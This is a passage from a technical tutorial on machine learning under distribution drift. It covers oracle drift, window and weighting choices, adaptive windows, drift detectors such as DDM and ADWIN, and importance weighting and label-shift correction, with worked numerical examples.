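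Brock and Nagler measure movement of the best predictor by comparing two *oracles*, the predictors that someone who knew the distributions would choose from the class. Give each past distribution $P_i$ a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. Ordinary ERM weights all past data equally, while a learner that discards old data gives them zero weight. Let $\bar{f}_w$ be the predictor with the lowest weighted past risk $\sum_i w_i R_i(f)$, and let $\bar{f}_t$ be the one with the lowest risk today. The *oracle drift* is

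$$R_t(\bar{f}_w) - R_t(\bar{f}_t),$$

the extra risk today of the best predictor for the weighted past. It is the third part of excess risk, which drift adds to the two that are present with IID data. If ERM on the weighted data picks $\hat{f}_w$, then

$$R_t(\hat{f}_w) - R_t^{\min} = \underbrace{R_t(\hat{f}_w) - R_t(\bar{f}_w)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{R_t(\bar{f}_w) - R_t(\bar{f}_t)}_{\text{oracle drift}} + \underbrace{R_t(\bar{f}_t) - R_t^{\min}}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

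In the simulation, both oracles always predict 0, whatever the weights, so the oracle drift is zero. For the two spam filters in the first section, the drift is 12 percentage points, because filter A was the best over the past as a whole but now errs on 20% of messages, compared with 8% for filter B.

When only the noise changes, there is no reason to discard old data. Brock and Nagler prove that linear regression on the whole history then has excess risk of order $p/n$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the usual rate for IID data. Here $p$ is the number of coefficients and $n$ the number of data points. A bound based on *discrepancy*, the largest difference in risk between two distributions over all predictors in the class, would count the extra noise as harmful.

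Growing noise is a form of concept shift, because it widens the distribution of labels for a given input. Whether it moves the best predictor depends on the loss function. Under squared loss, the best prediction is the mean, which this kind of noise does not change. But if a shop loses nine times as much on each item it runs short of as on each item left over, its best stock level is the 90th percentile of demand. With normally distributed noise of the same variances, this level would rise from 0.44 to 2.11 units above average demand.

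### When the rule stays fixed and the best line moves

The best predictor can also change while the labelling rule does not. Suppose that $y = x^2$ always holds, without noise, but the class contains only lines through the origin, $f(x) = ax$. In the past, the inputs were 1 and 2, equally often. The slope with the lowest mean squared error is

$$a = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2} = \frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 4}{1 + 4} = 1.8.$$

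Now the inputs change to 3 and 4, for which the best slope is $(27 + 64)/25 = 3.64$. The old line predicts 5.4 and 7.2 where the correct answers are 9 and 16, so its mean squared error on the new inputs is $(3.6^2 + 8.8^2)/2 = 45.2$. The new line's error is 2.88. The oracle drift is the difference, 42.32, and all of it comes from covariate shift.

The old line only approximated the curve between 1 and 2, and the curve is much steeper between 3 and 4. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) prove more generally, in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, that for a given average label at each input, the best-fitting linear function depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if that average is nonlinear in them. Two studies can therefore estimate different slopes for the same relationship only because they sampled different ranges of inputs.

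They also point out that a wrong model can look right over a narrow range of inputs. Even an excellent fit to past data therefore does not protect against covariate shift. If the past inputs had been 1 and 1.1, the best line would have had a mean squared error below 0.003 on them, but about 86 on inputs of 3 and 4.

Hinder and colleagues give a starker example for classification. Each input has two coordinates, and its label is positive if they have the same sign and negative otherwise. At first, all the inputs have a negative first coordinate, so a linear classifier can label every input correctly by predicting positive whenever the second coordinate is negative. Later, all the inputs have a positive first coordinate, and the same classifier is wrong every time.

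### When is covariate shift harmless?

A richer class can prevent this. If it consists of the curves $f(x) = ax^2$, then $a = 1$ is the best choice both for inputs of 1 and 2 and for inputs of 3 and 4. However, a class that contains the true rule may also contain other predictors that agree with it on all the old data. For example, if the class consists of the curves $f(x) = ax + bx^2$ and every past input was 1, then every curve with $a + b = 1$ fits the past data perfectly. One of them, $f(x) = x$, has a mean squared error of 90 on inputs of 3 and 4.

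Past inputs of 1 and 2 would have been enough to rule it out, because $x^2$ is the only curve in the class that fits both. For linear regression, Brock and Nagler likewise show that oracle drift is zero if the true rule is linear and the past inputs vary in every direction. More flexible classes need old inputs close to the new ones, since a very flexible curve can fit the data between 1 and 2 and do anything between 3 and 4.

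A learner can count on covariate shift not moving the best predictor only if its model class contains the true rule and the old data cover the new inputs well enough to identify that rule there. Reweighting the old data towards the new inputs can help when the class is too simple, but it cannot make up for inputs that the old data lack altogether.

Experiments by Hinder and colleagues fit this account. They tested eight learning methods on eight synthetic and three real-world datasets, to which they added artificial shifts. Changing only the inputs significantly reduced accuracy in almost every case, even for flexible methods such as decision trees. Training on data from both before and after such a change helped decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers most, but did not help the linear support vector machine or two other simple methods. Because the shifts were artificial, these results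 are only weak evidence of how much covariate shift reduces accuracy in practice.

Adding the date to the inputs formally turns any concept shift into covariate shift, because the labelling rule for a given input on a given date never changes. This doesn't solve the problem in general, because the learner still needs coverage and the old data never include tomorrow's date. Adding the month is more useful in the Santa hat example, because the data may include several earlier Decembers.

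### What an error rate can reveal

Many systems look for drift by monitoring their own errors. They predict the label of each new data point, record the loss and only then train on that point. If the recent average loss rises too far, they retrain from scratch.

Let $f_{\text{old}}$ be the best predictor in the class for the old distribution, and $f_{\text{new}}$ the best for the new one. The rise in the old predictor's risk has two parts:

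$$R_{\text{new}}(f_{\text{old}}) - R_{\text{old}}(f_{\text{old}}) = \underbrace{R_{\text{new}}(f_{\text{new}}) - R_{\text{old}}(f_{\text{old}})}_{\text{change in the lowest risk}} + \underbrace{R_{\text{new}}(f_{\text{old}}) - R_{\text{new}}(f_{\text{new}})}_{\text{oracle drift}}.$$

Monitoring measures only total error, so a rising error rate may mean that the task has become harder for every predictor or that a better predictor is now available.

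A steady error rate can be just as misleading. In the clinic, when half the patients have flu, the best rule is to diagnose flu in everyone with a fever. This rule is wrong for 10% of patients with flu and 10% of the others, so its error rate is 10% whatever the proportion with flu. When that proportion falls to 5%, a rule that never diagnoses flu is wrong only 5% of the time. The old rule now makes twice as many errors as necessary, although its error rate is still 10%.

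| Example | Change in the old predictor's risk | Change in the lowest risk | Oracle drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing noise | +2.60 | +2.60 | 0 |
| Line fitted to $y = x^2$ | +44.80 | +2.48 | 42.32 |
| Fever rule after the flu season | 0 | −5 points | 5 points |

Hinder and colleagues prove that a rise in error is an accurate sign that retraining would help, provided that the lowest risk in the class of predictors stays constant. The proof assumes enough data and a learner that converges on the best predictor in the class. If the lowest risk changes, monitoring the error can produce both false alarms and misses. It is hard to verify that the lowest risk is constant, because the error rate of one predictor gives only an upper limit on it.

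False alarms can make predictions worse if the learner responds by discarding data. In the simulation with growing noise, a learner that predicts the average of all 200 past labels has an expected excess risk of about 0.005. If it reacted to its rising losses by keeping only the last 20 labels, its expected excess risk would be about 0.12.

Comparing the current predictor with a second one trained on recent data is more informative, since the same noise affects both. If the second predictor does clearly better, the best predictor has probably moved. If it does no better, the task may have become harder, or the second predictor may have had too little recent data.

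## How far back should a learner look when the distribution drifts?

On the doubling-block sequence, the rule "repeat the last label" did far better than ERM on the whole history. That rule is ERM with a *window* of one, since it picks the constant that would have been right on the most recent data point. It does well here because the labels contain no noise. If random noise flipped one label in five, the rule would err on 32% of the steps within a block, because it fails whenever noise flips exactly one of two consecutive labels. Always predicting the block's more common label would err on 20%. A longer window averages out such noise but takes longer to reflect a new block.

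### The best window under steady drift

Suppose the data points are independent and the distribution can move by at most $\Delta$, the *drift rate*, in one step. (In the first section, $\Delta$ stood for the whole gap between the average past risk and the risk of the next prediction.) The classical measure of movement is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For losses between 0 and 1, no predictor's risk can change by more than this distance. So under the distribution from $i$ steps ago, every predictor's risk is within $i\Delta$ of its present value.

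A learner that uses the last $r$ data points faces two kinds of error. The average losses differ from their expected values by an amount of order $\sqrt{\nu/r}$, where $\nu$ is the VC dimension of the class. Those expected values in turn differ from the current risks by an amount of order at most $r\Delta$. With all constants set to 1, the total is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{r}} + r\Delta.$$

The first term falls as the window grows, and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives

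$$r^* = \left(\frac{\nu}{4\Delta^2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{\nu}{r^*}} + r^*\Delta = 3\left(\frac{\nu\Delta}{4}\right)^{1/3} \approx 1.9\,(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}.$$

The table shows the bound for $\nu = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.0001$.

| Window $r$ | Sampling error $\sqrt{\nu/r}$ | Drift error $r\Delta$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.010 | 0.326 |
| 630 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,000 | 0.071 | 0.200 | 0.271 |
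| 10,000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.032 |

The best window is about 630 data points. With a window of 10,000, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless, because no loss can be larger than 1. But halving or doubling the best window raises the bound by less than 15%, so a learner needs only a rough idea of the right length.

With IID data, a learner can make its estimation error arbitrarily small by collecting more data. Under steady drift, the best window has a fixed length, so a learner with ten million past data points gets the same bound of 0.19 as one with 630. More data per unit of time does help. If the spammers change their habits at the same daily rate but the filter receives eight times as many labelled messages a day, the drift per message falls to an eighth and the bound halves.

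Helmbold and Long began this line of work in 1991 with a model in which the input distribution was fixed and only the labelling rule drifted. A year later, Bartlett allowed the joint distribution of inputs and labels to drift by a limited amount per step. Long (1998) showed that a learner can achieve an error of order $(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$ above that of the best predictor in the class. According to *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012), Barve and Long proved that this rate is tight, meaning that no method can guarantee a better one for every sequence with that drift rate.

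A pair of coins shows why. One coin is always fair. The other was fair until 464 flips ago, and since then its chance of heads has risen by 0.0001 per flip, to about 54.6%. Over those flips, the drifting coin gives on average about 11 more heads than the fair one. But 11 is also the standard deviation of the number of heads from a fair coin, so nobody can reliably tell the two apart. Older flips don't help, because both coins were fair then. Any estimate of the present chance of heads must therefore be off by at least 2 percentage points for one of them. In general, if the chance of heads drifts by $\Delta$ per flip, a change of order $\Delta^{1/3}$ can stay hidden. If $\nu$ such coins take turns, each gets only one flip in $\nu$, and the hidden change grows to order $(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$.

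The rate improves if some predictor in the class is perfect at every step. The sampling error is then roughly $\nu/r$ instead of $\sqrt{\nu/r}$, so the learner needs fewer data points and can discard old ones sooner. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports, from the early literature, that the best achievable error in this case is of order $\sqrt{\nu\Delta}$. In the example, the best window would shrink to about 316 data points and the bound to 0.063.

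### Drift that does not accumulate

A limit on how far the distribution can move at each step allows it to keep moving in the same direction, but the actual drift may not add up this way. Suppose that 99% of a company's mail never changes in character and 1% is about the day's news. Today's distribution may differ from yesterday's by as much as 1%, but it differs from last year's by no more than that. All the old mail is therefore nearly as good as today's, though someone who knew only the daily limit would discard it in case the changes had added up.

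Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift*, use an example of this kind to argue for a more detailed description of drift. They study how to estimate a distribution over $k$ possible outcomes, and assume a separate limit on the distance between the present distribution and each earlier one. These limits must grow with age, without abrupt jumps. Let $r^*$ be the largest window length $r$ for which the limit on the oldest distribution in the window is at most $\sqrt{k/r}$. The smallest error that any method can guarantee is then of order $\sqrt{k/r^*}$. So a learner should extend its window until the oldest distribution in it may differ from the present one by about as much as the sampling error. Their lower bound also applies to learning classifiers with VC dimension $k$.

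If the distribution can move a distance of at most $i\Delta$ in $i$ steps, this rule gives the cube-root rate again. If the distance grows only with the square root of time, as it typically does in a random walk, the best guarantee for a fixed number of outcomes improves from order $\Delta^{1/3}$ to order $\Delta^{1/2}$.

### Weighting the past

A window counts each data point fully or not at all. *Weighted ERM* is more flexible. It chooses the predictor with the lowest weighted loss $\sum_i w_i\,\ell(f, z_i)$, where the weights add up to 1 and usually decline with age. If the losses are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$, their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2$. An ordinary average of $r$ losses has variance $\sigma^2/r$. The weighted data are therefore worth as much as

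$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

equally weighted data points. This number is the *effective sample size*.

A common choice is exponential weighting, in which each data point gets, say, 99% of the weight of the next newer one. Given a long history, the effective sample size is 199 and the average age of the data is 99 steps. A plain window of 199 data points has the same effective sample size and average age, so the two schemes do about equally well under steady drift in one direction. But a hundred steps after a sudden change, half the data in the window are out of date, compared with 37% of the exponential weight. After 199 steps, the window contains no data from before the change, while those data still have 14% of the exponential weight.

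Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, work out when each scheme is best. In their model, many small, unpredictable changes perturb a common parent distribution, and the perturbations at different times are correlated. If sampling noise is much larger than the perturbations, the learner should weight all data equally. If the perturbations are much larger, the best weights depend on how they are correlated over time. When each perturbation depends directly only on the one before, the best scheme gives extra weight to the latest batch and equal weight to all the others. When the pattern of dependence is slightly richer, the best scheme combines exponential weights with an even share for every batch.

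Their method, RIDER, mixes these three patterns in proportions chosen by cross-validation. They tested it on predicting gender from yearbook photographs, training models on pictures from before 1970 and testing them on later ones. Refitting each network's last layer with these weights raised the accuracy of a model trained by ERM from 80.9% to 84.0% and improved ten of the eleven methods they tried. Each figure is an average over only three training runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.5 points for the ERM model before refitting.

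Bounds for weighted ERM have also become sharper. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, split excess risk into a learning error, which covers estimation and approximation, and a drift error. For linear regression with $p$ coefficients, they prove that the learning error under squared loss is of order $p/n_{\text{eff}}$, up to logarithmic factors. General bounds based on uniform convergence give only $\sqrt{p/n_{\text{eff}}}$. With 10 coefficients and 1,000 effective data points, the two rates are 0.01 and 0.1. The result allows dependent data if the dependence fades quickly enough. It also holds for a family of weightings at once, so it remains valid if an analyst tries several of them and keeps the one that performed best in the past.

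The same analysis shows how to set a window after a sudden break. Suppose that the labels have noise of variance 1 and that their mean jumped by $J$ exactly $d$ steps ago. A window of $s \ge d$ labels estimates the new mean with expected squared error

$$\frac{1}{s} + J^2\left(1 - \frac{d}{s}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the break was $d = 100$ labels ago. A learner that uses only the labels since the break has an error of 0.01. If the jump was 1, using older labels can hardly reduce that error. If the jump was 0.1, the best window is 200 labels, half of them from before the break, and the error falls to 0.0075. If the jump was 0.05 and the history is very long, the learner should use all of it, which gives an error of about 0.0025.

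### Discrepancy and the movement of the best predictor

Total variation distance counts every difference between two distributions, including those that no predictor in the class can notice. If all email software changed a hidden header overnight, the distance would jump to 1, although filters that never read the header would perform just as before. Mohri and Muñoz Medina therefore used the discrepancy, the largest difference in risk over the class, which they adapted from research on transferring predictors between domains:

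$$\operatorname{disc}(P, Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} |R_P(f) - R_Q(f)|.$$

The discrepancy is zero for the hidden header. They proved that with a window of $r$ data points, the learner's risk exceeds that of the best predictor in the class by at most $(r+1)\Delta$ plus sampling error, where $\Delta$ now bounds the discrepancy between consecutive distributions. This gives the same cube-root rate as before, but with a drift rate that can be much smaller.

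Discrepancy can still exaggerate the harm from drift. For the two spam filters, filter A's risk rises from a past average of 3.8% to 20% now and filter B's does not change, so the discrepancy is 16.2 percentage points. The oracle drift is only 12 points. As in the first section, the discrepancy enters the bound twice, so the bound guarantees only that the harm is at most 32.4 points.

The exaggeration is far greater for squared loss and small changes. Suppose that the predictors are constants between −1 and 1, and that the average label has moved from 0 to 0.1 with the same noise. The old best constant, 0, now has a risk $0.1^2 = 0.01$ above the minimum, but the risk of predicting −1 has risen by $1.1^2 - 1^2 = 0.21$. The discrepancy is therefore 0.21, and the bound on oracle drift is 0.42, 42 times too large. If the average had moved by 0.01, the bound would be about 400 times too large.

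The risk under squared loss is shaped like a bowl, and discrepancy includes changes high on its steep sides, at predictors no sensible learner would choose. Near the bottom, the bowl is almost flat. The excess risk from a small sideways movement is therefore *second order*, or proportional to the square of the movement, while the discrepancy is *first order*, or proportional to the movement itself. Brock and Nagler prove that for linear regression the second-order description is exact up to constants, as long as the inputs vary enough in every direction. Discrepancy also responds to changes that do not move the best predictor, such as the growing noise in the previous section.

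The choice of measure affects how much data a learner keeps. If the best coefficients move by at most $\kappa$ per step, and we again set constants to 1, the two bounds on excess risk are

$$\underbrace{\frac{p}{r} + \kappa^2 r^2}_{\text{oracle drift}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{p}{r} + \kappa r}_{\text{discrepancy}}.$$

With $p = 10$ and $\kappa = 0.0001$, the oracle drift bound is lowest at a window of about 794, where it equals 0.019. The discrepancy bound is lowest at 316, where it equals 0.063. A learner that chose its window using the discrepancy bound would discard more than half of the useful data, and the oracle drift bound on its excess risk would rise to 0.033.

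This is consistent with the cube-root limit for classification. At the best window, the oracle-drift bound is of order $(p\kappa)^{2/3}$, the square of a cube-root rate. In both cases a movement of cube-root size goes undetected, but under squared loss the added risk scales with the square of that movement. The improvement depends on the risk being curved around its minimum. Brock and Nagler note that if the curvature vanishes, the quadratic bound can weaken or fail. The 0–1 loss lacks this curvature in general, and filter A's 12 extra errors per hundred messages are a first-order effect.

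### Growing the window until the data disagree

All these formulas require the drift rate, which a learner seldom knows. It also cannot directly measure the distance between today's distribution and last month's, because it has only one data point from today's. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, showed that a learner can still choose a good window.

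1. Start with a window of one data point.
2. For every predictor in the class, compare its average loss over the last $r$ data points with that over the last $2r$, and find the largest difference.
3. If this difference is at most four times a bound on the sampling error, which is of order $\sqrt{\nu/r}$, double the window and repeat step 2.
4. Otherwise, or if too few data points are left to double it, stop and keep the current window.

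Doubling the window from $r$ to $2r$ steps reduces sampling error. It can also add drift error, but no more than the discrepancy between the average distributions over the last $r$ and the last $2r$ steps. The algorithm can estimate this discrepancy because it has at least $r$ data points from each. If the estimate is too large to come from sampling error alone, the distribution must have moved substantially within the last $2r$ steps, and every longer window would include that movement.

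With high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of

$$\min_{r \le n}\left[\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{r}} + \max_{t < r}\operatorname{disc}(P_n, P_{n-t})\right],$$

apart from a tiny term that grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of $r$. This is essentially the bound that a learner who knew the drift could achieve, and it solves a problem that Hanneke and Yang had left open. If there is no drift, the algorithm uses at least half the data and loses almost nothing.

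But the constant factor can matter a great deal. In the example of the two spam filters, 9,000 messages came before the spammers changed their wording and 1,000 came after. For 95% confidence, the constants in the proof put the threshold at about 54 percentage points when $r$ is 1,024. Filter A's average loss is 20% over the last 1,024 messages and 11% over the last 2,048, a difference of only 9 points. The algorithm would keep doubling the window up to 8,192 messages, and ERM on that window still picks filter A. In practice, one would need a much lower threshold than the proof supports.

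Comparing every predictor also has drawbacks. It can be computationally hard for a rich class, and it ties the choice of window to discrepancy. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Huang and Wang, 2023) compares only the predictors the learner might actually use. Its method has these steps.

1. For each candidate window, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 data points, find the predictor with the lowest average loss on it.
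2. Test each window against every shorter one by running both predictors on the data in the shorter window.
3. Reject the longer window if its predictor does worse there by more than a threshold, which is lower for longer test windows because they are less noisy.
4. Choose the longest window that passes all its tests.

Huang and Wang sum this up as "expansion until proven guilty". In the spam example, training on the last 1,024 messages selects filter B, while a window of 4,096 or more selects filter A, which does about 12 points worse on those 1,024 messages. A threshold of five points, which is more than three standard errors, would rule out the longer windows. The window of 2,048 passes, even though half of its messages come from before the change, because it still favours filter B. Old data therefore rule out a window only if they make the choice of predictor worse. The theory doesn't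 specify the constant in the threshold, and Huang and Wang suggest choosing it by trying several values on an early stretch of data.

Their guarantee covers *dynamic regret*, the total excess over the best predictor at every step. Let $V$ be the total distance that the best parameters travel in $N$ steps, with $d$ parameters and one data point per step. If the risks are smooth and strongly curved, the dynamic regret is of order $N^{1/3}(Vd)^{2/3}$, plus smaller terms and up to logarithmic factors. If the best parameters move a steady distance $\kappa$ per step, then $V = \kappa N$ and the average regret per step is of order $(\kappa d)^{2/3}$, the same as for linear regression with a known drift rate. Without strong curvature, they measure drift by the change $\Delta$ in the risks themselves, and the average becomes $(\Delta d)^{1/3}$, the cube-root rate again. They also prove that no method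 can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

Total distance can overstate the difficulty, just as a limit per step can. Suppose the best constant alternately moves up by 0.001 and back down for a million steps. The total distance is about 1,000, so the bound based on $V$ is of order 10,000. But the constant stays within 0.001 of its starting value, and even a million data points with noise of variance 1 determine it only to within about 0.001. Huang and Wang's more detailed analysis treats the whole sequence as one nearly constant segment, with total regret that grows only logarithmically.

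Adaptation of this kind is possible because changes too small to detect also do little harm. In the earlier example, a jump of 0.05 in the mean becomes worth reacting to only after about 200 steps. Even then, the average of the new labels has a standard error of 0.07, which is larger than the jump. A learner that misses the jump at that point loses very little by using all its data.

### Drift detectors

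A simpler approach keeps all the data until an alarm goes off. *Drift detectors* monitor a statistic, most often the current predictor's error rate, and discard old data when the statistic changes by more than chance would explain. One of the best known is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004. It tracks the error rate since the last reset and its standard deviation, and records both values when their sum is lowest. It issues a warning when the current sum exceeds the recorded error rate by two recorded standard deviations, and an alarm when it exceeds it by three. After an alarm, the learner retrains on the data that have arrived since the warning.

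Suppose DDM monitors filter A, which errs on 2% of its first 9,000 messages and on 20% afterwards, and the lowest error rate DDM has recorded is close to 2%. The alarm comes about 150 messages after the change. By then, A has made about 18 more errors than B would have, and the learner can retrain on the roughly 75 messages received since the warning. If A had worked well for 90,000 messages before the change, the alarm would take about 460 messages, because a longer record dilutes the new errors.

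ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, avoids most of this dilution. It stores a window of recent losses and considers many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than a threshold, it drops the older part. In the version based on Hoeffding's inequality, with parts of $n_0$ and $n_1$ losses out of $n$ in total, the threshold is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}},$$

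where $\delta$ limits the probability of a false alarm at each step. With $\delta = 0.05$, ADWIN would detect the change in filter A after about 210 messages if the record contained 9,000 earlier ones, and after about 240 if it contained 90,000.

Every detector trades false alarms against delay. Reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.0001 makes ADWIN's guarantee against false alarms 500 times stricter and lengthens the delay from about 210 messages to about 315. Small changes take much longer to detect. If the error rate rose by 9 points instead of 18, ADWIN would need more than four times as many messages. A false alarm can make the learner discard thousands of useful labels and start again from a few dozen. Whether a false alarm or a late detection is worse depends on how common real changes are and how much data the class of predictors needs.

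Detectors take little computation because they use only one stream of losses, whereas the window-growing methods compare many predictors or train several. But the error rate is an unreliable sign of whether retraining would help, as the previous section showed. Huang and Wang's tests are less prone to false alarms from growing noise because they compare two predictors on the same data.

### The price of fast computation

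Most of these guarantees assume that the learner can carry out ERM on its chosen window, but for some classes this takes time exponential in the size of the problem. Ma and colleagues study what a fast algorithm can achieve for *halfspaces*, classifiers that divide the inputs with a flat boundary and give each side one label. In their model, the boundary may move as the distribution drifts, and noise flips each label with a probability that can vary between inputs but never exceeds some $\eta$ below 1/2. They also assume a *margin*, meaning that no input lies within distance $\gamma$ of the boundary.

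With unlimited computing time, a learner can keep the excess error in this setting to order $\Delta^{1/2}$, for a fixed margin and up to logarithmic factors. Their fast algorithm guarantees an error rate of at most $\eta$ plus a term of order $\Delta^{1/3}/\gamma$. It processes the data in blocks of order $\Delta^{-2/3}$ in length, again up to a logarithm, using the first half of each block to adjust the boundary step by step and the second half to select the best boundary it has tried. For $\Delta = 0.0001$, ignoring constants and the margin, the two bounds on excess error are 0.01 and 0.046.

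Ma and colleagues also give evidence that no fast algorithm can improve on the exponent of 1/3, even if noise flips every label with the same probability. This evidence depends on an unproven conjecture that a certain family of tests based on low-degree polynomials is as powerful as any fast algorithm for such problems. If the conjecture is right, limited computation adds to the error under drift, because a learner without enough time to extract everything from its window must settle for a less accurate predictor. Their algorithm also requires the drift rate in advance. The adaptive methods above do not, but they rely on ERM.

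### Distant forecasts, sudden breaks and late labels

Windows and weights estimate the present distribution, or at most the next one. A prediction for a more distant time must allow for further drift. At $\Delta = 0.0001$, predicting 1,000 steps ahead can add as much as 0.1 to the error. This increase does not depend on the window, so the best length in the first example is still about 630, but the bound rises from 0.19 to 0.29. If the distribution follows a trend, a window also lags behind it because the method cannot project the trend forward.

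No choice of window lets a learner foresee a sudden break. Brock and Nagler call prediction hopeless without further assumptions, because the next distribution may have nothing to do with the earlier ones. Huang and Wang's guarantee therefore includes a separate error term for each jump between segments, which grows with the square of the jump's size when the risks are strongly curved. Their method can limit how long predictions stay bad after a jump, but it cannot prevent the first bad ones. The online version also never goes back to data it has dropped, so it cannot reuse that data when earlier conditions return. A shop using it to forecast demand for Santa hats, for example, might have discarded last December's sales by the following autumn.

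All these methods also need labels, which often arrive late. A delay of 1,000 steps has the same effect on the bound as predicting 1,000 steps ahead. A lender, for example, may wait years to find out which borrowers default. If the economy changes in the meantime, neither a drift detector that monitors the error rate nor an adaptive window can respond until the first defaults come in, even though the lender already has the details of thousands of new applicants.

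## What can be done when the new data arrive without labels?

The lender at the end of the last section has the details of thousands of new applicants but does not yet know who will repay. Suppose these applicants all do a kind of work that did not exist when the lender made its old loans. They might all repay, or they might all default. The old records and the new applications would be the same in either case, so a method that uses only this information must make the same predictions in both. Every prediction that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so a method that errs on 30% of the applicants if they all repay errs on 70% if they all default. No method can keep its error rate below 50% in both cases.

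To adapt without labels, the learner has to assume that something has stayed the same, such as the labelling rule, the appearance of each class, or the model's tendency to be right when it is confident. The methods below differ mainly in which of these they assume.

### Reweighting the old data

Under covariate shift the labelling rule $P(y \mid x)$ is fixed and only the distribution of inputs changes, from $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ to $p_{\text{new}}(x)$. The risk on new data can then be rewritten as an average over old data:

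$$R_{\text{new}}(f) = \sum_{x,y} \ell(f,(x,y))\,p_{\text{new}}(x)\,P(y \mid x) = \sum_{x,y} \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,\ell(f,(x,y))\,p_{\text{old}}(x)\,P(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[w(x)\,\ell(f,z)\right],$$

where $w(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$. The middle step multiplies and divides by $p_{\text{old}}(x)$, so it requires that every input that can occur now could also have occurred before. *Importance weighting* means running ERM on the old labelled data with each loss multiplied by $w(x)$. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, developed the idea for maximum likelihood.

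The earlier example, which fits lines through the origin to $y = x^2$, can be changed so that the old data include all four inputs. Inputs 1 and 2 each make up 45% of the old data, and 3 and 4 each make up 5%. In the new data these proportions are reversed, so the weights are 1/9 for inputs 1 and 2, and 9 for inputs 3 and 4. Plain ERM gives a slope of 2.46, which has a mean squared error of 18.5 on the new data. Weighted ERM gives 3.6, the best slope for the new data, and reduces the error to 3.46.

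The weights are unnecessary if the model class contains the true rule, since Shimodaira shows that unweighted maximum likelihood is then optimal in large samples. If the model is wrong and the amount of data is moderate, the best weights lie between equal weights and the full density ratio.

In practice the learner has to estimate $w$, and one way is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. This needs no labels except "old" and "new". If the training set has equal numbers of each and the classifier gives an input a probability $g(x)$ of being new, Bayes' theorem gives

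$$w(x) = \frac{g(x)}{1 - g(x)}.$$

A probability of 90% gives a weight of 9, as for inputs 3 and 4 above. Probabilities of 99% and 99.5% give weights of 99 and 199, so an error of half a percentage point in the classifier's output can roughly double the influence of a data point.

Very unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, even when they are correct. The formula in the last section gives this size once the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and *FOSSIL* (2025) compares it to a correction that survey statisticians have used since the 1960s. In the example, the 1,000 old data points have an effective sample size of about 123, because the 100 or so with inputs of 3 and 4 carry 90% of the weight. Taking the square root of each weight is a compromise that nearly triples the effective sample size, to 360, and gives a slope of 3.33 with an error of 4.28, only a little above the minimum.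 *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a mathematical justification for such flattening and for capping the largest weights.

Reweighting reduces the effective sample size quickly as more inputs shift. If the input's coordinates are independent and normally distributed, and each mean moves by half a standard deviation, 10,000 old data points are worth about 7,800 with one coordinate and 67 with 20. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) connects the effective sample size to bounds on the reweighted predictor's error, so it makes sense to check it before trusting the weights.

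### Correcting the class proportions

Label shift is easier to correct, because the learner needs only one weight per class. The clinic's rule of diagnosing flu in everyone with a fever flags 90% of patients with flu (its true positive rate) and 10% of the others (its false positive rate). Under label shift these two rates stay fixed while the share of patients with flu, $\pi$, changes. If the rule now flags 34% of patients,

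$$0.34 = 0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1 - \pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{0.34 - 0.1}{0.9 - 0.1} = 0.3.$$

Without testing any of its patients, the clinic has found that 30% of them have flu. If half of the patients in the training data had flu, the weights are $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$ for patients with flu and $0.7/0.5 = 1.4$ for the rest. The clinic can use these weights in weighted ERM. Because they are fairly close to 1, 1,000 training patients still give an effective sample size of 862.

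Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this to any number of classes. Let $\hat{y}$ be the classifier's output. Since $\hat{y}$ depends on the label only through the input, and each class looks the same as before, the probability of each output given the true class is also unchanged. Summing over classes gives

$$P_{\text{new}}(\hat{y}) = \sum_y P_{\text{old}}(\hat{y}, y)\,w(y), \qquad w(y) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

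The numbers $P_{\text{old}}(\hat{y}, y)$ form the *confusion matrix*, which the learner estimates from held-out old data. The learner estimates the left-hand side by running the classifier on the new inputs, then solves the resulting linear equations for the weights. In the clinic, the weights are 0.6 and 1.4, which satisfy $0.34 = 0.45 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 1.4$ and $0.66 = 0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.45 \times 1.4$.

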